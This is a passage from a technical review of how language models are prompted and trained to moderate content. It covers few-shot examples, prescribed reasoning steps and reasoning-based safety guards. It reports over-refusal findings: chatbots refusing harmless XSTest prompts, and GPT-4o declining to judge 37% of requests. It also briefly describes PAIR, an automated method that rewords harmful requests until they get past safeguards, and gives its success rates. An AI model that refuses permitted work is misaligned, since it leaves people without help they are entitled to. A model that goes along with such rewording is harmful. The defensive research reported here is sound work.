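A separate comparison used posts that Bluesky had already moderated. In 27 cases, Gemma 4 classified a post as safe when given the full policy but flagged it when given prototypical examples. Human annotators agreed with the policy-based verdict in 22 of these cases. The wrongly flagged posts included mild insults such as "You're going to hell".

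Examples were also expensive, partly because many contained images. Labelling all 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $63 when the prompt contained the full policy and $2,001 when it contained prototypical examples. The experiment did not test the full policy together with a few well-chosen examples, which may be the most useful combination.

### Two examples alongside the rules

Dong and colleagues combined rules with examples by adding two solved examples to the prompts for both tasks in their GMP benchmark. They tested six models. In the first task, which was to list every violation in a post, average micro F1 rose by 0.001 and macro F1 did not change. In the second, where the rules varied between settings, average F1 rose by 0.030.

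The average change in listing violations was near zero, but individual models changed slightly in both directions. The share of correct labels that the model found fell by 0.043 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose by 0.038 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two examples in the prompt were an insult that broke three rules and a hostile phrase quoted in moderator training, which was safe. They could not illustrate all 12 categories, and neither mentioned drugs, religion or most of the other violations that models tend to miss.

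In the task with changing rules, one example called somebody "a complete clown" and was labelled safe because the rules allowed general insults. The other attacked poor people and broke a rule against discrimination. The average gains varied widely between the four settings:

| Setting | Are general insults allowed? | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding site | Yes | +0.073 |
| News broadcast | Yes | +0.024 |
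| Esports chat | Yes | +0.018 |
| Shopping site | No | +0.004 |

The clown example may have helped by showing that an offensive message can still be allowed. This would explain why the gain was smallest on the shopping site, which forbids all insults. It doesn't explain why the coding site gained so much more than the esports chat, though the coding site started with the lowest scores.

### Adding reasons to real posts

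Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network. They counted toxic language, spam and negative sentiment as harmful, so most posts labelled "harmful" were merely negative. Each prompt contained 48 examples, taken either from public datasets or from other Mastodon posts. In one version, every Mastodon example had a reason before its label. DeepSeek-V3 had written these reasons after seeing the correct labels.

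| Examples | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, labels only | 88.3% | 20.3% | 72.4% | 0.795 |
| Mastodon posts, labels only | 83.6% | 22.4% | 71.4% | 0.770 |
| Mastodon posts, with reasons | 80.0% | 1.9% | 96.6% | 0.875 |

Switching to examples from Mastodon made the results slightly worse, even though the test posts also came from Mastodon. Adding reasons to these examples cut false alarms from about 400 to 34, but the model missed about 43 more harmful posts.

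Zhang and colleagues suggest that bare labels on messy posts are hard to learn from. One Mastodon post reads "FUCK this show is so good", and a label alone does not show whether it was based on the swearing or the enthusiasm. Adding a reason can make clear that the swearing expresses enthusiasm and attacks nobody.

The experiment does not separate the effect of reading reasons from the effect of writing them. Since the examples put the reason before the label, Llama probably wrote a reason for each new post too. Repeating the experiment with the same examples, but making the model give its label first, would help to separate the two effects.

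False alarms would also be less common on ordinary traffic than in the test set. To build the set, the researchers ran Llama on 15,000 random posts and took half of their sample from the 16% that it flagged. Posts that Llama wrongly flags were therefore more common in the test than on Mastodon.

### When examples reduce accuracy

Examples sometimes hurt, possibly because they distort a model's internal representation of the question, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads. Ovcharov tested this on 12 open models, using news topics in Ukrainian and the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Among the ten models that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news and 3.4 points on court cases.

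Ovcharov measured how far the examples moved the representation just before the model answered. But prompts with examples were five to eight times as long, and length alone can move a representation. The study therefore included a control in which random text of the same length replaced the examples. Subtracting its effect leaves the shift due to the content of the examples:

$$\text{content shift} = \text{shift with examples} - \text{shift with random text}$$

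Random text produced 79% of the total shift for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 11% for Qwen3 32B. The total shift barely predicted whether examples helped (a correlation of 0.20), so its size can't be used as a sign that examples are doing damage. The content shift was a better predictor on the news task, where models with larger content shifts gained more (a correlation of 0.65). The control measured changes in representation, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that long prompts are harmless.

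The evidence about the examples' content is weaker. The correlation comes from ten models and falls to 0.50 without one of them. The losses were also small and not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on court cases, and Qwen3 14B lost 0.5 on court cases. Preventing Llama from drawing on the examples when it answered raised its news accuracy from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without examples. That gain is only seven articles out of 204, though Ovcharov takes it as proof that the examples harmed the model. None of these tests involved moderation, but the same control could show how much of an effect on moderation comes from what the examples say.

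### Learning from examples while writing out reasoning

When a prompt contains examples, written reasoning can make it harder for a model to learn from them. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine benchmarks where the model has to work out a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. For instance, it might see a few lists of numbers, each with a transformed version, and have to transform a new list in the same way. The examples contained no written reasoning. Direct answers beat chain-of-thought answers by 5.1 percentage points on average. The researchers varied the number of examples on two of the benchmarks, and the gap widened as they added more.

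They identified two causes. The first is that a reasoning trace separates the examples from the answer. To isolate this effect, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text got longer. Moving the model's reasoning before the examples, so that the answer came right after them, improved accuracy substantially, but it remained lower than when models answered without reasoning.

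The second cause is that the reasoning often states the wrong rule. Models were better at applying a rule the experimenters gave them than at working one out. On MiniSCAN, a benchmark of translation from an invented language, models both worked out the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their chain-of-thought answers were correct. They had apparently learned some patterns from the examples without being able to state them. On two benchmarks, the irrelevant text did less damage than real reasoning, which suggests that a wrong rule can be worse than no stated rule.

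The vehicle experiment described earlier had a similar result. Models that wrote out their reasoning settled on a simple rule and ignored the exceptions. A moderation model could likewise read the forum's past decisions, write that jokes are acceptable unless they mention a member, and then wrongly remove the friendly joke about Dave. However, the loss may be smaller in moderation than on invented patterns, because moderation examples build on ideas the model has already learned, such as insult and threat. Even in these experiments, the relative advantage of direct answers was 10% on text tasks, compared with 42% on symbolic ones.

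These results are compatible with the improvement on Mastodon, where every example came with a reason. The model therefore did not have to infer from the labels alone why each post was harmful or harmless.

### Examples for reasoning models

The evidence that examples hurt reasoning models comes mostly from mathematics, science and puzzles. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models worked solutions to similar problems, with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by less, 4 to 8%.

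The models often confused the new problem with the example. In one case, the example had a rule against two neighbours being together. The new problem allowed two people to sit side by side but not three, and the model still applied the stricter rule. A moderation model could make the same mistake if its prompt included a past decision from a forum that bans all insults, when the forum under review bans only insults about gender.

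Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by having models extract a general lesson from the example and then answer the new question without seeing the example again. This also helped GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, raising its AIME score from 34% without examples to 48%. A moderation team could try this by turning past decisions into short written notes, though the experiment did not test moderation.

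Later results on puzzles are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every puzzle without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Examples can also hurt models without built-in reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed almost perfect.

The Bluesky study is more direct evidence for moderation. Qwen3.5 reasons before it answers, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3% of random posts under the full policy. It flagged 22% with prototypical examples and 33% with contextual ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also reasons, stayed below 6% with all three kinds of example. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout, which are not reasoning models, flagged 55% and 49% with contextual examples. Reasoning did not prevent Qwen3.5 from over-flagging, but the models differ in too many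 other ways to show whether reasoning reduced or increased it.

Examples can also keep a reasoning model focused on the right evidence. In the grade-prediction task of Gema and colleagues, solved cases did this for Claude Opus 4 because they included the actual grades and so showed which facts mattered. Moderation examples could do the same if they included pairs of posts that differ only in the feature that decides the verdict.

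## Telling the model which steps to write

The prompt "Think step by step" lets the model decide what its reasoning trace contains. A developer can instead specify the steps, for example by requiring one sentence about what the user wants before any verdict. The developer can put this requirement in the prompt or train the model on traces that all have the same parts.

### Stating the user's intent before the verdict

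Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "How do I open a locked car without the key?" A classifier that has to state the user's intent before its label could write any of these sentences:

| Stated intent | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The user has locked the keys in their own car and wants to get back in. | Safe |
| The user wants to break into somebody else's car. | Harmful |
| The user wants to know how to open a locked car without its key. | Depends on the policy about such advice |

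The first two sentences are guesses that go beyond the request. Most people who ask this have probably locked themselves out, so the second guess would usually cause a false alarm. Once the model has written that the user is a thief, it is unlikely to call the request safe. The third sentence stays within what the user wrote, so the model can decide the rest by applying the policy.

Ferrao and colleagues gave their annotators a similar rule. For each of the 1,275 difficult prompts described earlier, annotators wrote a sentence about the user's goal, without assuming motives that the text didn't support. The researchers then tested whether these sentences helped models classify prompts. The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on two validation sets.

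| | Label only | Intent, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Fine-tuning on the annotated prompts | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Prompting the model to state the user's intent helped less than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and combining the two added nothing. Fine-tuning on human-written intents helped much more. One likely reason is that a model without this fine-tuning often misstates the user's goal on difficult prompts. Llama's intents were less similar in meaning to the annotators' intents (0.50) than the annotators' intents were to one another (0.62).

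Ferrao and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a small student model learns from text written by a larger teacher model. The teacher saw the correct label and wrote an explanation for it. The three conditions paired the explanation with no intent, an intent written by the teacher, or an intent written by a human. A condition with intents did best in nine of the 12 teacher-student pairs, and in six of those nine the intents were human-written. But two of the three conditions included intents, so by chance alone one of them would do best in eight of the 12 pairs.

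The best student, Gemma 3 12B, averaged 0.822 on five test benchmarks. Without the intents, it scored 0.800 when trained with the original dataset's labels and 0.811 with the annotators' new labels, so half of the improvement came from relabelling the prompts.

Another method trained Llama to prefer the human-written intent and label over wrong alternatives it had generated. The selected run scored 0.812, compared with 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the average over ten different sets of alternatives was only 0.795. A variant that targeted inaccurate intents with correct labels averaged 0.786, below ordinary fine-tuning.

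The highest score came from reinforcement learning with four prescribed steps. The model had to state the literal request, consider its purpose, distinguish discussing a sensitive topic from enabling harm, and name any category that the request violated. For the locked car, a good trace could be:

> The user asks how to open a locked car without a key. People often need this after locking themselves out, and nothing here suggests that the car belongs to someone else. The request does not promote theft. No category applies. Intent: learn how to open a locked car without its key. Safe.

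Rewarding only the correct format and label gave an average F1 of 0.818. Adding a reward for intents that a judge model rated as matching the human-written ones raised this to 0.836. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training. The extra reward helped most on XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words (0.904 to 0.958), and on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations (0.685 to 0.743). Scores fell slightly on two of the other three benchmarks. Both versions of the model wrote an intent, so this comparison shows the value of rewarding accurate intents but not how much writing them helps.

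A misread intent can lead to a wrong verdict. One prompt asked for a chemistry professor's account of making a "hypothetical" substance with properties like those of ricin, a deadly poison. The fine-tuned model repeated the cover story as the intent and labelled the prompt safe. After preference training, the model mentioned the toxin and labelled the prompt harmful.

A model can still choose the wrong label after stating the intent correctly. Given the request "Impersonate a data scientist", the fine-tuned model stated the intent correctly but labeled the request harmful. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote the same intent and labeled the request safe. About 30% of the fine-tuned model's errors remained after both kinds of preference training and reinforcement learning.

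Chatbots can also state the intent behind a request before they reply. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned three models to do this, using 100 jailbreaks and a larger number of harmless requests. They attacked the models with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewording a harmful request to get past the safeguards. The table shows how often the attack got a reply with the maximum harmfulness score.

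| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Prompt that asks for the intent first | 32% | 89% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary safe replies | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning to state the intent first | 19% | 22% | 40% |

A defence can lower harmful compliance just by making a model refuse more often. Yeo and colleagues tested for this with 250 XSTest prompts and found that intent training lowered over-refusal for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Prompting for the intent raised over-refusal, perhaps because the prompt also included a safety reminder. One test question was how to "smash" an exam next week. The intent-trained model interpreted this as wanting to do well, while models with other defences refused or interpreted it as a question about cheating.

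The training set for ordinary safety fine-tuning contained no jailbreaks, so the comparison with it is flawed. Some of the advantage may come from training on disguised requests. A fairer control would use the same jailbreaks, harmless requests and replies, with the intents removed.

### Taking a character's perspective

For questions about beliefs, the model is usually told to work out what a character knows. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this step in *Think Twice*, in a method called SimToM. The method draws on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's position.

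In their example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. A man replaces it with oat milk while she isn't looking. She adds cinnamon, and the customer gets the drink. The question is which latte the woman thinks the customer received. SimToM calls the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events the woman knows about. The model writes that she filled a cup with whole milk, added cinnamon and served the drink.
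2. The second prompt contains only this shortened story and the question. The model answers whole milk with cinnamon.

The second prompt leaves out the man's swap, so the model is less likely to confuse what happened with what the woman believes. Wilf and colleagues tested the method on ToMi and BigToM, two sets of short stories with two answer options per question. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on false-belief questions:

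| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| SimToM's two steps in a single prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Two calls, with ordinary reasoning in the first | 31.8% | 37.3% |
| SimToM with perspectives written by people | 96.0% | 96.0% |

Neither making two calls nor prescribing the steps was enough on its own to match SimToM. SimToM probably worked because combining them removed the misleading events from the second prompt. Scores were high when humans wrote the perspectives, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the first step. GPT-4 also improved on ToMi, from 74.3% with step-by-step reasoning to 87.8% with SimToM. It did not improve on BigToM, where it already scored above 90%.

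Removing events works when a narrator has described everything that happened, but real situations often require filling in what somebody might know or want. Wilf and colleagues looked at 30 questions about everyday situations, including one about why a love interest had not answered a message. The model sensibly suggested that the person was busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it invented facts. A moderator who sees one message from a stranger also has to fill in what the sender might know or want.

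*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* retested SimToM on a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B, and found only a small gain. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the model scored 49.7% with SimToM and 46.4% when it answered directly. Training raised the score much more. Fine-tuning on answers brought it to 83.1%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 78.7% without a reasoning trace and 89.1% with one.

This is good evidence that writing a trace can help a trained model, because the base model and the training questions were the same. More than half of the ten-point gap came from questions about characters' attitudes, on which the model scored 36% without a trace and 76% with one. But the traces were open-ended, so the result does not show that a developer should prescribe the steps.

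*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) compares open-ended traces with a single prescribed step. In that step, the model had to write an if-then rule connecting what a character had seen or believed to what they would do, and then answer. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker secretly swaps it for almond milk. A suitable rule would be "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte."

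The table gives average accuracy for five Qwen2.5 models on four benchmarks.

| Method | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45.5% (answer only) | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct outputs | 66.7% (answer only) | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.0% (open-ended reasoning) | 74.2% |

Training the models to imitate rules made their answers worse, but having them write their own rules and rewarding correct answers improved them. The rules were about half as long as the open-ended traces. To check whether the rules helped because they were shorter, Oh and colleagues trained models to write shorter open-ended traces for HiToM. The 7B model scored 44.4% with long traces, 46.1% with short ones and 60.0% with rules, so brevity explains little of the difference.

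Shortcuts in the benchmarks might explain more of it. With reinforcement learning, rules added between 11 and 12 points on average on HiToM and ToMi, but only about four on BigToM and two on OpenToM. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* lists HiToM and ToMi among the benchmarks that models can partly solve with simple tricks, such as the one that works on the green pepper story. An if-then rule can easily express such a trick, and the reward depended only on the answer and the format, not on whether the rule made sense.

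*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded the quality of the reasoning. Its models had to identify the social cues in a story, infer what the cues revealed about the characters' minds, clarify their goals, and then choose an answer. The training rewarded correct answers, as well as reasoning that followed this order, drew inferences supported by the story, and was neither too long nor repetitive. Separate models judged the order and the inferences.

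One question concerns Grimmo, a robot in an underground world who has never seen the sky or a human. He spins on the spot, and the model has to choose what he might be imitating: a floating cloud, a rotating planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. The fully trained model wrote that Grimmo had never seen the heavens or humans but had glowing fungi around him, and chose the mushroom. A version trained without the reward for supported inferences suggested a planet's rotation, though it also wrote that Grimmo might never have seen one.

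Wu and colleagues trained on 700 difficult questions and tested on eight benchmarks, six of them unrelated to the training set. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Before training | Without rewards for the reasoning | With all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 70% | 73% |

Most of the larger model's gain came from practice on hard questions with a reward for correct answers, while the rewards for reasoning contributed about half of the smaller model's gain. Removing only the reward for following the four stages lowered each model's score by about two points, so the fixed order seems to help a little, though less than the overall improvement might suggest. Steps can also be prescribed without fixing their order. *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose and arrange six kinds of step,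 such as observing behaviour and explaining its cause.

### Comparing a post with a definition

In content moderation, a developer can have the model compare a post with each part of a written definition. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested a version of this, Guided-CoT, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. They used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. Many governments have adopted it, but its treatment of criticism of Israel is controversial.

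The table lists the five prescribed steps and what a good trace could contain at each step for this invented post: "A speaker at last night's rally said Jews run the banks. Shameful that people clapped."

| Step | Trace |
|---|---|
| Break down how the author wrote the post | The author reports a claim and then criticises the audience. |
| Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation or news | The claim is reported speech, and "shameful" is criticism. |
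| Decide whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness | The author raises awareness of it. |
| Compare the post with the definition and its examples | The speaker's claim is antisemitic, but the author rejects it. |
| Judge the author's stance towards Jewish people | The author objects to hostility towards them. The post is not antisemitic. |

The fourth step contains the whole comparison with the definition. A stricter version would give each clause and example its own line in the trace.

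Patel and colleagues tested eight open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma and two reasoning models, on 11,315 Twitter posts. Human annotators had labeled 17% of the posts antisemitic. The comparison prompts included the definition alone, the definition with its examples, and "Let's think step by step".

The main comparison left out the two Gemma models and used each model's majority verdict from 30 judgments of every post. Guided-CoT raised F1 by between 0.03 and 0.13 over step-by-step prompting. Llama 3.1 70B had the best score, 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than with either step-by-step prompting or the definition and examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, perhaps partly because it refused to answer less often under Guided-CoT. When each model gave only one answer per post, Mistral 8B did better with ordinary step-by-step prompting than with Guided-CoT.

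To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Scores fell without the steps about tone, purpose and stance. The step of breaking down the post helped only Mistral 8B. Most models seemed to score higher without the step of comparing the post with the definition. The definition was still in the prompt, so models may have applied it without being told to again. The study therefore supports asking about the author's purpose more strongly than checking a definition clause by clause.

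Prescribed steps also can't supply missing context. The annotators could look at images, links and replies, while the models received only the text. In some cases the models missed, their explanations included requests for more context, which Patel and colleagues agreed was necessary.

### Guidance or reasoning?

Prescribing steps makes the model write intermediate results and also tells it what to look for. A model's own trace adds no new information about a post, but a developer's instructions can add information about how annotators judge such posts. Patel and colleagues designed their steps to imitate how human annotators work. The instruction to look for quotations and news reports may help even if the model writes nothing about them.

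More guidance does not always help, however. Adding examples to the definition of antisemitism lowered the scores of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B. The same guidance may work better as a set of questions, either because the questions are clearer or because the model has to write out answers to them. Four prompts would help to separate these explanations:

| | Label only | Written reasoning, then label |
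|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | A | B |
| Policy and a checklist | C | D |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of the checklist without written reasoning, and comparing C with D measures the effect of writing out the steps under the same guidance. Patel and colleagues compared prompts like B and D, which both elicit reasoning but differ in guidance. Even their simplest prompts let the model write freely before giving its label, so none of them fully matches A. None of the studies in this section tested a prompt like C.

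Length also needs a control. A checklist of irrelevant questions, such as whether the post is in the past tense, could produce a trace as long as the one in D. If this checklist improved the verdicts as much as D, the content of the steps would not explain the gain.

As a useful control, Ferrao and colleagues could train Llama on the same human-written intents but put the label first. The model would still learn from the annotators' sentences, but the intent it wrote for a new prompt would come too late to affect the label. If this version also scored about 0.750, the benefit would come from what the model learned in training, and developers could save time by stopping the output after the label.

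## Safety classifiers trained to reason

Ferrao and colleagues trained their classifier on sentences written by people, which limited them to about a thousand examples. Most reasoning guards learn from traces that a stronger model wrote, so they can train on a hundred times as many. Two earlier projects on hate speech, HARE (2023) and HateCOT (2024), trained models on machine-written explanations of why posts were or were not hateful.

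*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HateCOT, then trained it to prefer its explanations of correct labels to its explanations of wrong ones. With 6% of the training data from HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the model reached a macro F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for a version trained on all the data without explanations. On tweets containing covert hate, the model scored 0.69 with 7% of the data, while the label-only version scored 0.62. Explanations may therefore let a model learn from fewer examples, although the extra labelled posts in HateCOT could account for some of the benefit.

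### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights (1B, 3B and 8B) to give three verdicts on an exchange with a chatbot: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The training had three stages:

1. GPT-4o received each request, the reply and the correct labels, and wrote the reasoning that led to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each.
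2. Supervised fine-tuning taught the Llama models to reproduce the trace and then the labels.
3. Preference training concentrated on hard cases. The fine-tuned model judged each example several times, with some randomness in its wording. If it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the researchers paired a right output with a wrong one and trained the model to make the right one more likely relative to the other.

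Suppose the request is "Write a scene in which a burglar teaches his nephew to pick a lock", and its label is "harmless". In three of four attempts, the model writes that this is fiction and calls it harmless. In the fourth, it writes that the user wants help with burglary. The third stage would pair one of the correct traces with the incorrect one. In this stage, examples that the model usually gets wrong get up to 20% more weight, and those it usually gets right get up to 20% less.

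GPT-4o received the label before it wrote its traces, so they justify a given verdict and may not resemble the reasoning needed to reach it unaided. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher in the same way and found that its traces often explicitly mentioned the supplied label. They had to filter out those traces and generate new ones.

GuardReasoner 8B reached an average F1 of 84.09 out of 100 over the three tasks, 5.47 points above GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, although the paper's abstract gives the lead as 5.74. Comparisons with general chatbots need caution because they often declined to judge harmful material. GPT-4o rejected 37% of requests, and Liu and colleagues counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal".

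Their comparison with label-only training is more informative. The table gives average F1 for each stage.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Traces and labels | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Traces and labels, then preference training | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Reasoning traces seem to add between 6 and 16 points, and preference training adds less than one. However, the label-only models get worse as they get larger, which suggests a problem with their training, and a weak baseline would make traces look more useful than they are. The 8B model's F1 for detecting refusals was 87.65 when trained only on the WildGuard dataset and 56.57 when trained on the full mixture of datasets.

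The traces did help people find mistakes in the test labels. Three annotators reviewed cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the official label, and they could see its explanation. After their corrections, the 8B model's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while GPT-4o's F1 with chain-of-thought prompting rose from 78.00 to 81.28. The corrected labels probably favour GuardReasoner, since the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors and read its arguments. An operator who wants to audit decisions may still find such explanations worth generating.

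### The same training without the traces

To test whether the traces were responsible for the gains, Na trained two versions of each model on GuardReasoner's public training set of 127,465 examples. One version was trained to write the trace and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. The optimiser and training schedule were the same for both. Each score is an average over three training runs.

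| Model | Weights | F1 with traces | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The Llama comparison is the most important. The label-only Llama scored as well as the version with traces. It also scored almost seven points higher than the GuardReasoner paper's label-only 1B model, which started from the same Llama model. A better baseline therefore removes most of GuardReasoner's apparent gain at this size. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which had longer training and the preference stage, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, 0.63 points above the label-only Llama.

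T5 scored seven points lower with traces, perhaps because it learned from GPT-4o's correct traces but at test time had to continue from its own, including any mistakes. Na treats this result only as supporting evidence.

LeanGuard, in the last row, is an encoder that reads the whole message in one pass and scores the possible verdicts without generating text. It did better than both released GuardReasoner models in the comparison, the 1B and the 3B.

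Na then had the reasoning guard write several new traces for each message and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of messages. Na concludes that the guard usually settles on a verdict first and then justifies it. Stability alone is weak evidence for this, because a guard that needs its reasoning to reach a verdict could also reach the same one each time.

A second test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Na trained it on the state at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the trace. Its average confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late, though a flat average could hide opposite changes on individual messages. The label-only Llama did equally well, which is stronger evidence that the trace was unnecessary.

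LeanGuard and the reasoning guard differ most at a strict threshold. When each could wrongly flag only 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. After the reasoning guard writes its argument, nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold has little effect. Na does not report this measure for the label-only Llama, so some of the difference may come from the type of model.

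### How far this result reaches

The Llama comparison used three runs per version, with a spread of up to 0.4 points between runs, so it could miss a true difference of about one point in either direction. Training also lasted one epoch (one pass through the data), whereas GuardReasoner's fine-tuning lasted three. Learning to write a useful reasoning trace may take longer than learning to choose a label, so the short training could have lowered the reasoning version's scores.

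Model size also limits Na's result. Na concludes that traces do not help at 3B either, but the only evidence at that size is that GuardReasoner-3B scored below LeanGuard, which is a different kind of model. Sreedhar and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the WildGuard data for five epochs, with and without traces, and average F1 on standard safety tests was 84.1 with traces and 83.2 without. This gain is compatible with Na's result, because a difference this small could go undetected in three runs.

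LeanGuard's own score doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because ModernBERT is a newer model with different pretraining. Na therefore claims only that a small encoder is good enough for these tests. Most of the test messages were also short, and LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B while reading only the first 512 tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about long conversations in which the harm emerges gradually.

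The training and test data were also similar, since WildGuard, BeaverTails and ToxicChat each supplied examples to both. A model that has seen tens of thousands of decisions made under roughly the same definition of harm can learn the annotators' habits from labels alone. It never has to read a policy, because the prompt never gives it a new one. Reasoning is more likely to help when the definition is new to the model.

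### What a trace costs

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's compute, using this formula:

$$\frac{\text{cost of the reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of the encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1) \times \frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, |θ| is the number of weights in the reasoning guard, and |φ| is the number in the encoder. The encoder makes one pass over the message. The reasoning guard makes one pass for each token of the trace and one for the verdict, and each pass takes more compute because the model is larger. With a trace of 100 tokens, the ratio of the guard's compute to the encoder's is 101 × 1.24/0.395, or about 317.

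In practice, this formula overstates the computation. It assumes the model rereads the whole message for every token it generates, but models normally store their earlier calculations and process only the new token. For a 500-token message and a 250-token trace, the reasoning guard then processes about 750 tokens and the encoder 500. Since the guard is also about 3.1 times the encoder's size, it does about 3.1 × 1.5, or roughly 5, times as much computation.

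The delay can be much greater than this, because the tokens have to come one after another and the computer must read all the model's weights for each one. Handling many requests together spreads the cost of those reads. This probably explains why published measurements differ so widely:

| Comparison | Without a written trace | With one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner's 8B model and its label-only baseline | 13.9 ms | 35.8 ms | 2.6 |
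| Sreedhar and colleagues' 8B models | 19 ms | about 51 ms | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, both 8B | 111 ms | 4,408 ms | 40 |
| ResponseGuard (2B) and GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 68 ms | 10,120 ms | 150 |

The first two rows give the average time per request when a server handles many at once. The third row is from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026), and the fourth is from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026). Their long times suggest that the guards handled one request at a time. A platform checking a backlog of posts overnight might therefore pay about three times as much for reasoning, while a person waiting for a reply could wait several seconds longer.

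Shorter traces considerably reduce the time that reasoning adds. When Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense its traces from an average of 15 sentences to one, the guard trained on them took only 35% longer than the label-only version and still had an F1 of 84.1 on standard tests. The one-sentence traces did not work as well when the policy changed.

### Supplying the policy with each message

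A conventional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples, so a company that changes its policy has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open models that take the policy as input along with the content. A gaming forum could give one of these models its definition of cheating, read the model's reasoning for wrongly flagged posts, and revise the definition without retraining the model.

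OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI recommends this kind of reasoning for new or changing harms, for subtle subjects, and for risks with too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the same models.

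The scores come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, the model received several policies at once and got credit for a message only if it classified it correctly under every policy.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
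| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
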